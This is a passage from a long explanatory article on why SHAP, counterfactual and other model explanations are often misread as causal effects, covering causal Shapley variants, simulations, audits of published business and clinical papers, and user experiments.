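Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. A lender can rerun the applicant's file with debts of £9,000, £8,000 and so on, and report what happens, which addresses the applicant's actual question. This takes many more runs when many features change at once. If the model's output can't change too steeply, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90 percent of the cases where small changes to ten features matter, with no false alarms. A computer can do that quickly for a credit model.

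### When a causal reading is justified

Sometimes a calculation on a predictive model does give a causal effect in the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence between two formulas. One is the *partial dependence plot*, a common chart of how a model's predictions vary with a feature. To find its height at a debt of £5,000, one sets everybody's debt to £5,000, leaves their other features alone, and averages the predictions:

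average over everyone of: model's prediction for (debt = £5,000, this person's other features)

The other is the *back-door adjustment*, published by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 1993. It gives the average outcome if someone actually set everyone's debt to £5,000, which Pearl writes as do(debt = £5,000):

average over everyone of: expected outcome for (debt = £5,000, this person's other features)

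An accurate model's prediction is the expected outcome, so the two formulas are the same. The partial dependence plot is also the marginal v(S) for a single feature. One calculation can therefore describe how an input affects the program and how debt affects borrowers. The first reading always holds, but the second needs further conditions:

- The model must predict well.
- None of the other features may be an effect of the feature in question.
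- The other features must block every *back-door path*, meaning every chain of causal links that connects the feature to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the feature. Roughly speaking, they must account for all common causes, including any that nobody recorded.

Checking the last two conditions takes a causal diagram, which someone has to draw from knowledge of the subject.

In the example with debt and cards, the partial dependence plot rises by 2 for each unit of debt and is flat for cards, whichever story is true. If debt comes first, the flat line for cards is correct, because debt is the common cause and the model includes it. If cards come first, the flat line is wrong, because cards cause trouble by increasing debt, which the plot holds fixed. If trouble comes first, the rising line for debt is wrong, because debt is an effect of the outcome.

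Adding more features to the model isn't always safer. If two unrelated variables both influence a third, called a *collider*, including the collider in the model can create a misleading association between them.

Zhao and Hastie try a causal interpretation on a well-known dataset of air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features, such as the crime rate or the distance to the centre, and that these features block all the back-door paths. Their plots suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a common cause they missed. One can't learn much more than this about causes from a predictive model without an experiment, and even this required two substantial assumptions.

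### Interpretable models carry the same risk

All these conditions apply equally to a model that anyone can read. Epidemiologists call forgetting this the *Table 2 fallacy*. Medical papers often estimate the effect of one treatment or exposure with a regression, a weighted sum that also includes other variables to adjust for common causes. The weights of all the variables then appear in one table, often the paper's second, and readers take each weight as the effect of its variable. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name in 2013.

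A regression adjusts each variable for all the others in the model, but estimating each variable's effect may require adjusting for a different set. If cards lead to debt, a regression of trouble on debt and cards gives debt a weight of 2, which is its true effect, but gives cards a weight of 0, when their true effect is 1.6. A regression on cards alone would give the correct 1.6. If debt leads to cards instead, that regression would still give 1.6, but the true effect of cards would be 0.

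*Reflection on modern methods* therefore advises researchers that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, says the weights of the adjustment variables aren't even worth reporting.

A causal reading of an interpretable credit model is even less justified than one of such a regression, because the model's features were chosen to predict default, not to estimate the effect of even one variable.

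Zhao and Hastie recall a medical case in which this could have led to deaths. A program that learns readable rules found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the hospital's records because asthma patients went straight to intensive care, where better treatment improved their chances. If doctors had used the rule to decide who could safely go home, they might have sent away some of the patients most at risk. The problem was easier to spot because doctors could read the rule and knew that asthma harms the lungs, but a misleading rule about debt or credit cards would probably look less odd.

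### Adding a causal graph to the calculation

If the data can't settle which causal story is true, researchers can supply one as an extra input. Several versions of the Shapley value take this input as a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. These versions differ in how they use the graph and in whether they explain the model's output or the real outcome.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) still explains the model's output, but it considers how that output would change if someone changed the customer's real features. If having more cards leads people to borrow, then cards affect the output indirectly, through debt, and receive some of the attribution. The paper's example is a model that predicts bike rentals from the season and the temperature. If the model uses only temperature, marginal attribution explains a 13-degree day the same way in autumn and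 winter, although 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter. The paper's method takes this difference into account and can also separate a feature's direct effect from its indirect one.

Frye and colleagues proposed *asymmetric* Shapley values, which use the graph to restrict the orderings in the Shapley formula so that causes come before their effects. If cards come first, they get 1.6 and debt gets the remaining 0.4. In 2022, Jung and colleagues proposed *do-Shapley*, which replaces the model's output with the real outcome, so v(S) becomes the expected trouble if someone actually set the features in S to the customer's values.

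The most recent version is *cc-Shapley*, short for "causal context", from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. It deals with colliders. In their main example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on both diabetes and breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

About 15 percent of patients are diabetic. Suppose a patient's blood sugar reading is 145. If the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the expected reading is about 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so the patient is almost certainly diabetic. If the patient ate 100 grams, the expected readings are 125 and 165. The actual reading is exactly halfway between them, so the chance of diabetes stays at 15 percent. A good model will therefore give a lower estimate for the same reading when breakfast was large,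 and standard Shapley values will show a large breakfast counting against diabetes. This description is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the feature under study differently from the others. They *observe* the feature whose importance they want to measure and *set* the rest:

expected outcome given (feature i observed, S set by intervention) − expected outcome given (S set by intervention)

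They then average these differences with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer carries any information about diabetes, so breakfast has nothing to explain away and its share is zero, as it should be. In a second, simulated example, a high body mass index was a cause of diabetes. Standard Shapley values made it appear to count against diabetes, and the new method removed this reversal.

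Applied to the customer with debt and cards, the methods give the following shares, with debt first in each pair.

| | If debt comes first | If cards come first | If trouble comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1.6 | 0 and 0 |
| Marginal | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Conditional | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 |
| Causal Shapley | 2 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 2 and 0 |
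| Do-Shapley | 2 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 2 and 0.8 |

Only do-Shapley gives different shares for all three stories. But its shares aren't the full effects if cards come first, because it divides a total of 2 between the features. Causal Shapley values still give debt a share of 2 if trouble comes first, because entering a higher debt would change the model's output but not the customer's trouble.

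The cc-Shapley values also stay positive in that case. This is deliberate, because Martin and Haufe want to know which features are informative about the outcome, and a symptom is informative about a disease without causing it. Do-Shapley gives glucose no importance in the breakfast example, which is correct about causes but useless to a doctor making a diagnosis. So "causal" in a method's name doesn't guarantee that its numbers are causal effects. Martin and Haufe also drop the rule that the shares must add up to the prediction minus the average.

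All these methods need the graph, and most assume that an expert provides it. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn it from the data instead. They use the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if they are independent once other variables are taken into account. In the example with debt and cards, it would show that cards and trouble are independent once debt is known. This is true in all three stories, so its results couldn't distinguish them. A second algorithm would then list the possible effects of debt as 2, 2 and 0. Causal SHAP works with averages of such effects, and the average here is 4/3, which isn't the effect of debt in any of the stories.

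If the relationships are linear and the noise doesn't follow a normal distribution, an algorithm can use the shape of the noise to recover a causal graph from data. Martin and Haufe did this with simulated data. But their method assumes no hidden common causes, and they admit that finding a valid graph usually takes expert knowledge. The method also takes a lot of computation, because with 20 features, each feature has over half a million possible contexts, and each context requires two fitted models.

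A lender that trusts its graph enough to use one of these methods could also use the graph to estimate the effect of debt on repayment directly, using back-door adjustment if the data include the necessary features. The estimate would be in ordinary units, such as percentage points of default risk per £1,000 owed, and the lender wouldn't have to divide it among the features.

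## Simulations and audits of published research

Researchers can measure how far a causal reading of SHAP goes wrong only if they already know what causes the outcome in their data. They rarely know this for real records, so they write a program that generates artificial ones, train a model on them, and compare the model's SHAP explanation with the causes written into the program.

### A subscription business with known causes

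SHAP's documentation contains a warning based on such a simulation, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. Dillon, LaRiviere and their Microsoft colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, generated records for 10,000 customers of an imaginary subscription business. They trained XGBoost to predict who would renew, using eight features such as the customer's discount, monthly usage and number of reported bugs. They withheld two others that helped to generate the data: how much each customer needed the product, and how many bugs the customer ran into.

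SHAP ranked the discount, advertising spending and reported bugs as the three most important features. Its values for five of the eight features compare with the true effects as follows:

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | A better economy raises predicted renewal | Positive |
| Sales calls | More calls raise it a little | Positive, and larger than SHAP suggests |
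| Advertising spending | More spending raises it | None |
| Reported bugs | More reports raise it | None |
| Discount | A bigger discount lowers it | Slightly positive |

A causal interpretation is least accurate for the top three features. The finance department could still use the model to forecast revenue, because customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew.

The model gives the discount the wrong sign because its inputs leave out the customer's need for the product. In the simulation, need is a score that mostly lies between −2 and 2, and the sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Under the program's formulas, the average discount is about 19 percent for a customer with a score of 1 and 31 percent for one with a score of −1. The chance of renewal depends on an index. Compared with the second customer, the first customer's greater need raises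 that index by 0.36, and the smaller discount lowers it by only about 0.006. Customers with small discounts therefore renew more often, even though a discount slightly improves any given customer's chance of renewing.

Customers who need the product also report more bugs, because they use it more and so run into more bugs, and because they report a larger share of the ones they find. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, but running into one makes renewal slightly less likely.

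Advertising spending misleads for a different reason, since the model includes the common causes of spending and renewal. The imaginary company spends more on heavy users and on customers whose product was recently upgraded, and both groups renew more often. Advertising spending combines information from both features, and XGBoost favours simple models, so the model relies on spending instead of the two features. Dillon and colleagues point out that a chief engineer would object to a plan to introduce more bugs, but the idea that advertising keeps customers doesn't look odd. The company might discover the mistake only after raising its advertising budget.

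The causal reading is correct for the economy because the economy is independent of everything else that affects renewal, including factors that are not among the model's inputs.

### What double machine learning can repair

*Double machine learning* is a method for estimating one feature's causal effect while adjusting for others. For advertising, it has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders, and subtract its predictions from the actual spending.
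2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract its predictions from the actual outcomes.
3. Check whether what is left of spending predicts what is left of renewal.

If advertising works, customers who received more of it than their usage and upgrades would predict should also renew more often than expected. In the simulation they didn't. Dillon and colleagues got a p-value of 0.85, meaning that chance alone would very often produce a result at least this far from zero, so the method correctly found no evidence of an effect.

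They then applied the method to the discount, adjusting for all seven other recorded features, and it estimated a large *negative* effect. Those features reveal only part of a customer's need, so what remains of both the discount and renewal after the first step still depends on need. Data on more customers wouldn't help, because the method can't adjust for something nobody recorded.

The company could solve this by assigning discounts at random, so that they would no longer be linked to need. Dillon and colleagues also mention designs that use partial randomness. For example, if discounts started at $5,000 in monthly revenue, the company could compare customers just above and just below that threshold.

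Sales calls lead to other interactions with the customer, which also encourage renewal, and the model divides the credit for renewal between the two features. Dillon and colleagues recover the full effect of calls by leaving interactions out. If they had adjusted for them in double machine learning, they would have estimated only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through interactions.

An analyst without the causal graph may not know whether to adjust for a feature or drop it. Dillon and colleagues think adjusting is generally safer, because it tends to hide or split real effects, whereas failing to adjust tends to suggest effects that don't exist. But adjusting for a collider can also suggest effects that don't exist.

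### Eighty-one simulated datasets

Dillon and colleagues designed their example to show the problem, so it can't show how common it is. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Wang, Ragodos and colleagues ran a broader test on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the strength of the correlations between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions in the true formula. For each dataset, they tried many kinds of model and explained the best one with SHAP and LIME.

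They couldn't simply compare the sign of a SHAP value with the sign of the true effect, because a SHAP value mixes a feature's effect with the feature's distance from its average. In a linear model with marginal attribution, it equals

weight × (this person's value − average value)

Suppose each £1,000 of debt adds 1.5 points of risk, and the average debt is £4,000. An applicant who owes £2,000 gets a SHAP value of −3 for debt, although debt increases risk. One who owes £4,000 gets 0. But if the first applicant's debt rises to £3,000, the SHAP value rises from −3 to −1.5. This change of +1.5 has the right sign because the average cancels out.

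Wang and colleagues therefore defined two measures:

- *Direction alignment* is how often the SHAP value and the true outcome move the same way when someone nudges a feature and holds the others fixed. If the true outcome barely moves, the SHAP value should barely move either. For LIME, the weight in its local sum gives the direction. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve.
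- *Strength alignment* is the rank correlation between two orderings of the features by importance. One comes from explaining the trained model and the other from applying the same explanation method to the true formula.

On average, both methods scored high on both measures, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5. With five features, that could mean the first- and third-ranked features had swapped places, and so had the fourth and fifth. LIME's direction alignment also fell to about 0.5 on some datasets, where its directions were no better than chance. Researchers with real data have no true formula to check against, so they can't easily tell whether the explanations of their own model are this unreliable.

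The test somewhat favored the methods because the true formula used only features available to the model, with no unobserved factor like the customer's hidden need. Strength alignment also assumes SHAP's definition of importance, since it compares SHAP values with other SHAP values. A perfect score would mean that the trained model was a good substitute for the true formula, but not that the most important feature was the best one to change.

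### Why accurate models still mislead

More accurate models gave better explanations, and SHAP's direction alignment rose by about 0.10 with each five-point increase in percentage accuracy. But accuracy wasn't enough, which the Rashomon set helps to explain. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other, and ranked the features for each model. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature came first in one model and eleventh in another. Such large differences were unusual, and a feature's rank typically varied by about two places in 20.

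Correlation between features did the most damage, since it lets models substitute one feature for another.

Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, gives a second reason. Developers often make a model deliberately wrong because it will then predict better. A model's expected squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, is

bias² + variance

where bias is how far its estimates are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample to the next. Suppose the true effect of a feature is 2, and an unbiased method gives estimates that average 2 with a standard deviation of 3. Its expected squared error is 9. Halving every estimate gives an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the error falls to 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. The halved estimates are better for prediction, but anyone who read them as effects would think the feature half as powerful as it is.

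The LASSO, a popular technique, shrinks weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This often improves prediction even when most of the features matter, so a weight of zero is weak evidence that a feature has no effect. A feature can also look important only because it was measured more precisely than the others.

For Del Giudice, using a predictive model as an explanation is a fallacy only if the researcher has not considered these trade-offs. The conclusion may still be true, and some methods reduce the problem.

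Wang and colleagues tested several remedies. Averaging SHAP values over the ten best models improved the directions somewhat, as did averaging LIME over repeated runs, but some serious failures remained. Their most useful finding was that the ranking of features was more likely to be right when the ten models agreed on it, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was less informative about direction, where the correlations were 0.33 and 0.22. Agreement on predictions was almost useless for judging the ranking.

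A researcher can run this check on real data, since it doesn't require the true formula. But it wouldn't expose a hidden confounder. Any accurate model of the subscription business would learn that customers with large discounts tend to leave, so ten such models could agree and still lead the company to the wrong policy.

### What business researchers conclude from SHAP

Wang and colleagues also reviewed how researchers used these tools in 181 business papers, including working papers, that relied substantially on SHAP or LIME. People and a language model classified each paper, and the team then settled disagreements. SHAP appeared in 94 percent of the papers and LIME in 13 percent. Nearly all the papers ranked features by importance, and three-quarters also described the direction of each feature's influence.

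These are legitimate descriptions of a model, but 42.5 percent of the papers treated them as evidence about the data behind it. The rate was 16.1 percent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 percent among the other 125. Stricter reviewing might explain the difference, as might the papers' topics or the researchers' training.

Wang and colleagues give several examples. Park and Kim (2024) took SHAP values as a sign of which smartphone features customers prefer. Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) argued that SHAP revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and based advice to managers on it. Berger (2023) recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

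Some of the wording that Wang and colleagues collected is wrong even as a description of the model. One example is the claim that a positive SHAP value shows that a variable has "a facilitative effect" on the outcome. The applicant who owes £2,000 is a counterexample, because debt raises that applicant's risk but still gets a negative value. Another example is the recommendation to choose features whose SHAP values are positive on average. In a linear model, every feature's marginal SHAP values average zero across the comparison population, so this average does not indicate whether the feature helps.

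Wang and colleagues judged what the papers claimed, not whether it was true, so the 42.5 percent is not a rate of false conclusions. Their simulations suggest that many claims about direction could be right. The figure is also not a rate of explicitly causal claims, because a statement that customers with a certain feature are more likely to leave may describe only a correlation. Such a statement becomes dangerous when a manager acts on it, as with the advice drawn from the hotel study.

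### Risk factors in clinical papers

Clinical researchers also use SHAP heavily. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, found explanation methods in 64 studies, most often SHAP. The studies usually gave one ranking of features for the whole model, and few connected it to a treatment decision. The review didn't count causal claims, so it doesn't provide a medical equivalent of the 42.5 percent. Individual papers can show what kinds of claims researchers make, but not how common those claims are.

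Fan, Klatt and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of recovery from multiple organ dysfunction syndrome in pediatric sepsis patients*, trained a random forest to predict which children would recover within a week. They used SHAP to find the features most relevant to the predictions and "thereby determine risk factors among patient characteristics". This is reasonable in the common sense of "risk factor" as anything that helps predict an outcome, but doctors also use the term for causes they might treat. One of the 44 features was the concentration of oxygen the child was breathing. Doctors give more oxygen to sicker children, so a high concentration could predict a poor outcome without contributing to it, much as asthma predicted survival in the pneumonia records.

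By contrast, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on fertility treatment, has a passage headed "Interpretability versus causality". It warns that the high importance of embryo quality or the woman's age isn't evidence that changing either would change the chance of a live birth. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, about calcium in the heart's arteries, puts a similar warning in the caption of its SHAP chart, where hurried readers will probably see it.

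Other papers include the warning but still describe their results in causal terms. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, studied 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain. They state that SHAP "does not infer causality", in a passage headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis". In their results, however, they call certain features of the brain scans the "main risk drivers" and say that low values of some had "protective effects". They also altered the scan features of a borderline patient, saw the predicted risk change, and took this as support for a hypothesis that uneven density in the blood clot carries information about recovery. The experiment shows that the model's predictions depend on those features, but it adds no evidence about clots beyond the model's training data.

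The same paper shows how far the term "interpretable" has drifted from Rudin's meaning, since the model in its title is a random forest with SHAP attached. Luo and colleagues claim that SHAP solves the interpretability problem, citing Lundberg and Lee as well as Rudin's paper against explaining black boxes. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.806 for logistic regression on the same 14 features. Eight of those features are abstract measurements of image texture, so the regression wouldn't have been easy to understand, but readers could at least have seen how it calculated its predictions.

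Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, set out to identify "key risk factors" for the return of a bacterial liver abscess. They say they strictly separated statistical association from causal plausibility. Type 2 diabetes was one of their nine predictors, but blood glucose was left out, like the measure of need in the subscription example. They thought it potentially relevant but excluded it because more than 20 percent of the values were missing. Some of the importance of diabetes could therefore reflect poorly controlled blood sugar, which a doctor could treat. The SHAP ranking can't separate the contribution of blood sugar from that of diabetes itself.

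### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

The best defence of using SHAP on scientific data is that it can give researchers hypotheses to test. Wang and colleagues agree that explanations can suggest which variables deserve a proper test, but they object to using explanations to confirm a hypothesis.

They point to Senoner and colleagues (2022), who used SHAP to work out how production settings affected quality in semiconductor manufacturing, then tested the resulting ideas in a real factory. Zhang and Luo (2023), studying restaurant survival, used SHAP to select promising features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, which adapt random forests to causal questions. The factory test is stronger evidence because causal forests, like SHAP, generally can't correct for unrecorded confounders in observational data.

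Calling a result "hypothesis-generating", as Luo and colleagues do, is useful only if someone then tests the hypothesis. They recommend checking their model on patients from other hospitals. This is a sensible test of its predictions, but it wouldn't show what causes a poor recovery, because the same confounding may exist in every hospital. Fan and colleagues did check their model this way, and it had an AUC of 0.791 on Swiss children and 0.764 on children in Chicago. These results are good evidence that the model predicts well, but they are not evidence that its most important features are causes.

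SHAP also affects which hypotheses get tested. If a manager at the simulated subscription business worked down the SHAP ranking, they would start with discounts, advertising and reported bugs. Randomised trials would correct the mistaken ideas about discounts and advertising, but trials cost money, and the manager might run out before testing sales calls, whose effect SHAP understated. The manager would never think of testing the customer's need for the product, because it isn't in the ranking.

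## Experiments on whether people read explanations as causal

A manager who acts on a SHAP ranking may have already believed what it seems to show. Researchers can test whether explanations change people's beliefs by showing explanations to a randomly chosen group and withholding them from others.

It also matters whether researchers ask people for predictions or for advice. Most people would expect employees who rent penthouse flats to earn more than those who don't, but few would advise a friend to rent one to get a pay rise, because they don't think renting a penthouse causes higher pay. If an explanation changes people's advice but not their predictions, it has probably changed what they think about causes.

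### Advice for Tom

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) used this difference in an experiment with 93 people from the UK and Ireland. Each person imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary, and considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others seem irrelevant, such as an office plant, or are more likely to result from high pay, such as expensive clothes or a penthouse.

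The researchers split the participants into three groups:

- 30 people heard nothing about AI;
- 31 people learned that an AI system using these factors had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000;
- 32 people got the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, the questions were whether they would expect employees who own one to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one to try to raise his salary. The table shows the results for all nine factors together.

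| Comparison | Expected link with salary | Advice to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, against no AI | Different (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction only | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | Stronger (p < 0.001) |

Learning that an AI used these factors affected what people expected, but only the explanations affected their advice. A correlation is some evidence of a cause, so someone who learned that plant owners earn more might reasonably recommend a plant a little more strongly. But that person's expectation should have risen too, and there was no clear sign that it did. The explanations affected advice about the more doubtful factors, but made no significant difference to advice about education or the choice between the public and private sectors, where people's recommendations were already strong.

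The effect was small. Which group a person was in accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in advice (η² = 0.03), and Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered. The true evidence may be weaker still. For the statistical test they used, the standard formula for this figure is

η² = (H − k + 1) ÷ (n − k)

where H is the test result (27), k is the number of groups (3) and n is the number of observations. It gives 0.03 if n is 837, which is 93 people times nine factors. The test therefore seems to have treated one person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. Some people are freer with advice than others, so the ratings aren't independent, and the p-values are probably too low.

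Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads that a plant would have changed the prediction, and is then asked whether Tom should buy one, could easily conclude that the expected answer is yes. Tom was also imaginary, so bad advice would not have harmed anyone.

### A warning about correlation

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment, with 271 new participants, tested a simple remedy, a note shown to half the people in each condition. The set-up was otherwise the same. For people who got explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors don't necessarily cause higher salaries, and that the explanations are about those correlations too. The idea came from research on correcting misinformation and on health warnings.

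Without the note, the explanations again led to stronger advice than the prediction alone. With the note, people who saw explanations gave weaker advice (p = 0.01), and their advice no longer differed clearly from that of people who saw only the prediction. The note had no clear effect on what people expected plant owners to earn. A good warning should leave those expectations unchanged, because the correlation may be real even if the causal reading is wrong.

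People who had seen both the explanations and the note still gave stronger advice than people who had never heard of the system. In this experiment, the prediction alone was enough to strengthen people's advice, and the note didn't undo that.

Participants also saw this note on a page of its own and again before they answered the questions. A single line in a caption, like the warning in the paper on calcium in the heart's arteries, may well have less effect. And if the second experiment also treated every rating as if it came from a separate person, the evidence that the note works is weaker than a p-value of 0.01 suggests. A warning is easy to add, so it is worth including, but a lender can't assume that it will stop people from reading explanations as causal.

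### Why "if" can sound like "because"

Counterfactual explanations may be especially easy to read as causal because people use the same kind of sentence in everyday talk about causes. Celar and Byrne (2023) review the psychology behind this in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. People who hear or think of a sentence like "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time" become more willing to agree that the lack of time caused the low marks.

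One theory is that a counterfactual makes people imagine both what happened and the alternative from the start. In experiments, people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both, while people who hear a "because" sentence look only at pictures of what happened. Comparing two situations that differ in one respect is also a natural way to judge what caused an outcome. Tešić and Hahn give the example of a runner who loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People blame the painkiller more if they know the runner could have taken another one without this side effect, and less if the alternative would also have caused fatigue.

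Counterfactuals also help people plan. "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" leads easily to "I will study more". In the same way, a reader who learns that an office plant would have changed a prediction can easily suggest that Tom get one.

The wording of many explanations makes a causal reading even easier. In Celar and Byrne's experiments, an app judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One of its explanations was that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. That sentence is about Elliot's blood alcohol and doesn't mention the app. Tešić and Hahn's explanations mentioned the AI system each time, and people still gave stronger advice, so mentioning the system isn't enough to prevent a causal reading.

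Celar and Byrne compared counterfactuals with "because" explanations that had the same content. The 177 participants in their first experiment rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with them. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions about who was over the limit or which chemicals were safe, and those who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate. The app's decisions and explanations were correct in both experiments. This suggests that counterfactuals can teach people about the subject itself, which is helpful if the model reflects the real causes but harmful otherwise.

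These experiments did not compare counterfactuals with a SHAP table. The psychology gives a reason to expect that counterfactuals would mislead people about causes more often than the table would, but the advice to Tom doesn't show that they do.

### Reading more than the explanation contains

People can also draw wrong conclusions about the model from an explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations described two interpretable models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, that predict the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The explanations were faithful to the models, so any mistake was the reader's.

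For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't. For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. So the correct response to the statement that raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk was "cannot infer from the explanation".

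| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the coefficients in the study's regression.)

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On questions about what the explanations left out, people did better than guessing only with the counterfactual. People who misread the importance chart were more confident in their answers than those who recognised its limits.

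Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-read most. People did understand the map and the chart better than the counterfactual, and over-read them more. But they found the model itself the hardest to understand and over-read it almost as often as the map and the chart, with no significant difference, so ease of understanding can't be the only reason people over-read. The statements also differed from one explanation to another, so some may have been harder to judge.

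Prior knowledge may be part of the reason. Many people know that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and could have used it to fill in what the chart didn't show. If so, they used beliefs about the world to draw conclusions about a program, while Tešić and Hahn's participants did the reverse.

People were worse at recognising the limits of explanations for the decision tree than for the logistic regression, although trees look easier to follow. Replacing a black box with an interpretable model removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but people can still read too much into the explanation they get.

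### How people fill the gaps

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, asked nine people to reason aloud about explanations, to find out where these extra conclusions come from. All nine had applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. They saw three explanations of why a neural network had given an applicant, Alex, a score of 31:

- a chart of SHAP values;
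- a counterfactual;
- a set of curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

The participants could usually read what an explanation showed. When a question went beyond that, they rarely said that the explanation was not enough to answer it, and instead made an assumption about how it worked and reasoned from there. Three of them used the SHAP chart to plan what Alex should change. One noted that three features had counted against Alex and inferred that their values were too low and should go up. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a negative share doesn't reliably show which way the score would move if Alex changed the feature.

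Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, although it gives only a small set of changes that would alter the outcome. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves and expected Alex's curves to apply to other applicants.

Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help, even though the answer to every question was now on the screen. People tended to choose a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with a more suitable explanation had similar trouble, because it never told people what was wrong with their first conclusion.

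The researchers therefore built a chatbot that does. If someone looking at a curve asks which feature matters most, it explains why the curve can't show that, then produces an explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people, each of whom saw either SHAP charts or curves. Some people got only the explanation and a short description of it. Others could question a limited chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and the rest used the full version. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without a chatbot. The table shows how often they recognised that they couldn't answer a question from an explanation.

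| | No chatbot | Chatbot that states limits | Chatbot that also gives a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. People who used the full version also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart, not merely to answer "cannot tell" more often. However, the chatbot users took the test right after several minutes of practice, while the people without a chatbot had no comparable practice, and nobody checked whether the improvement lasted even a day.

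All the questions were also about the network's score. Someone could answer every one correctly and still believe that whatever raises the score makes a person better at repaying debt. The full chatbot might encourage this belief. People looking at SHAP charts often asked what the applicant should change. A counterfactual can answer that, but this kind of explanation also led people to recommend an office plant. Xuan and colleagues could test this by adding a question about what would help the applicant repay and having the chatbot include a warning like the one in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment.

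### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

A misreading does more damage if people still act on it when they no longer see the explanation. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) looked for such lasting effects in two experiments that paid participants more for better decisions.

In the first experiment, 607 members of the public played an investment game. The investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or invest them with a borrower. If the borrower repays, the investor ends up with 20 units; if not, the investor ends up with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay. Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was.

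Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers alone. They then made 20 decisions with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and about half of the participants also saw a LIME explanation of each prediction. Finally, they decided about the original ten borrowers again without help, but nobody told them the borrowers were the same.

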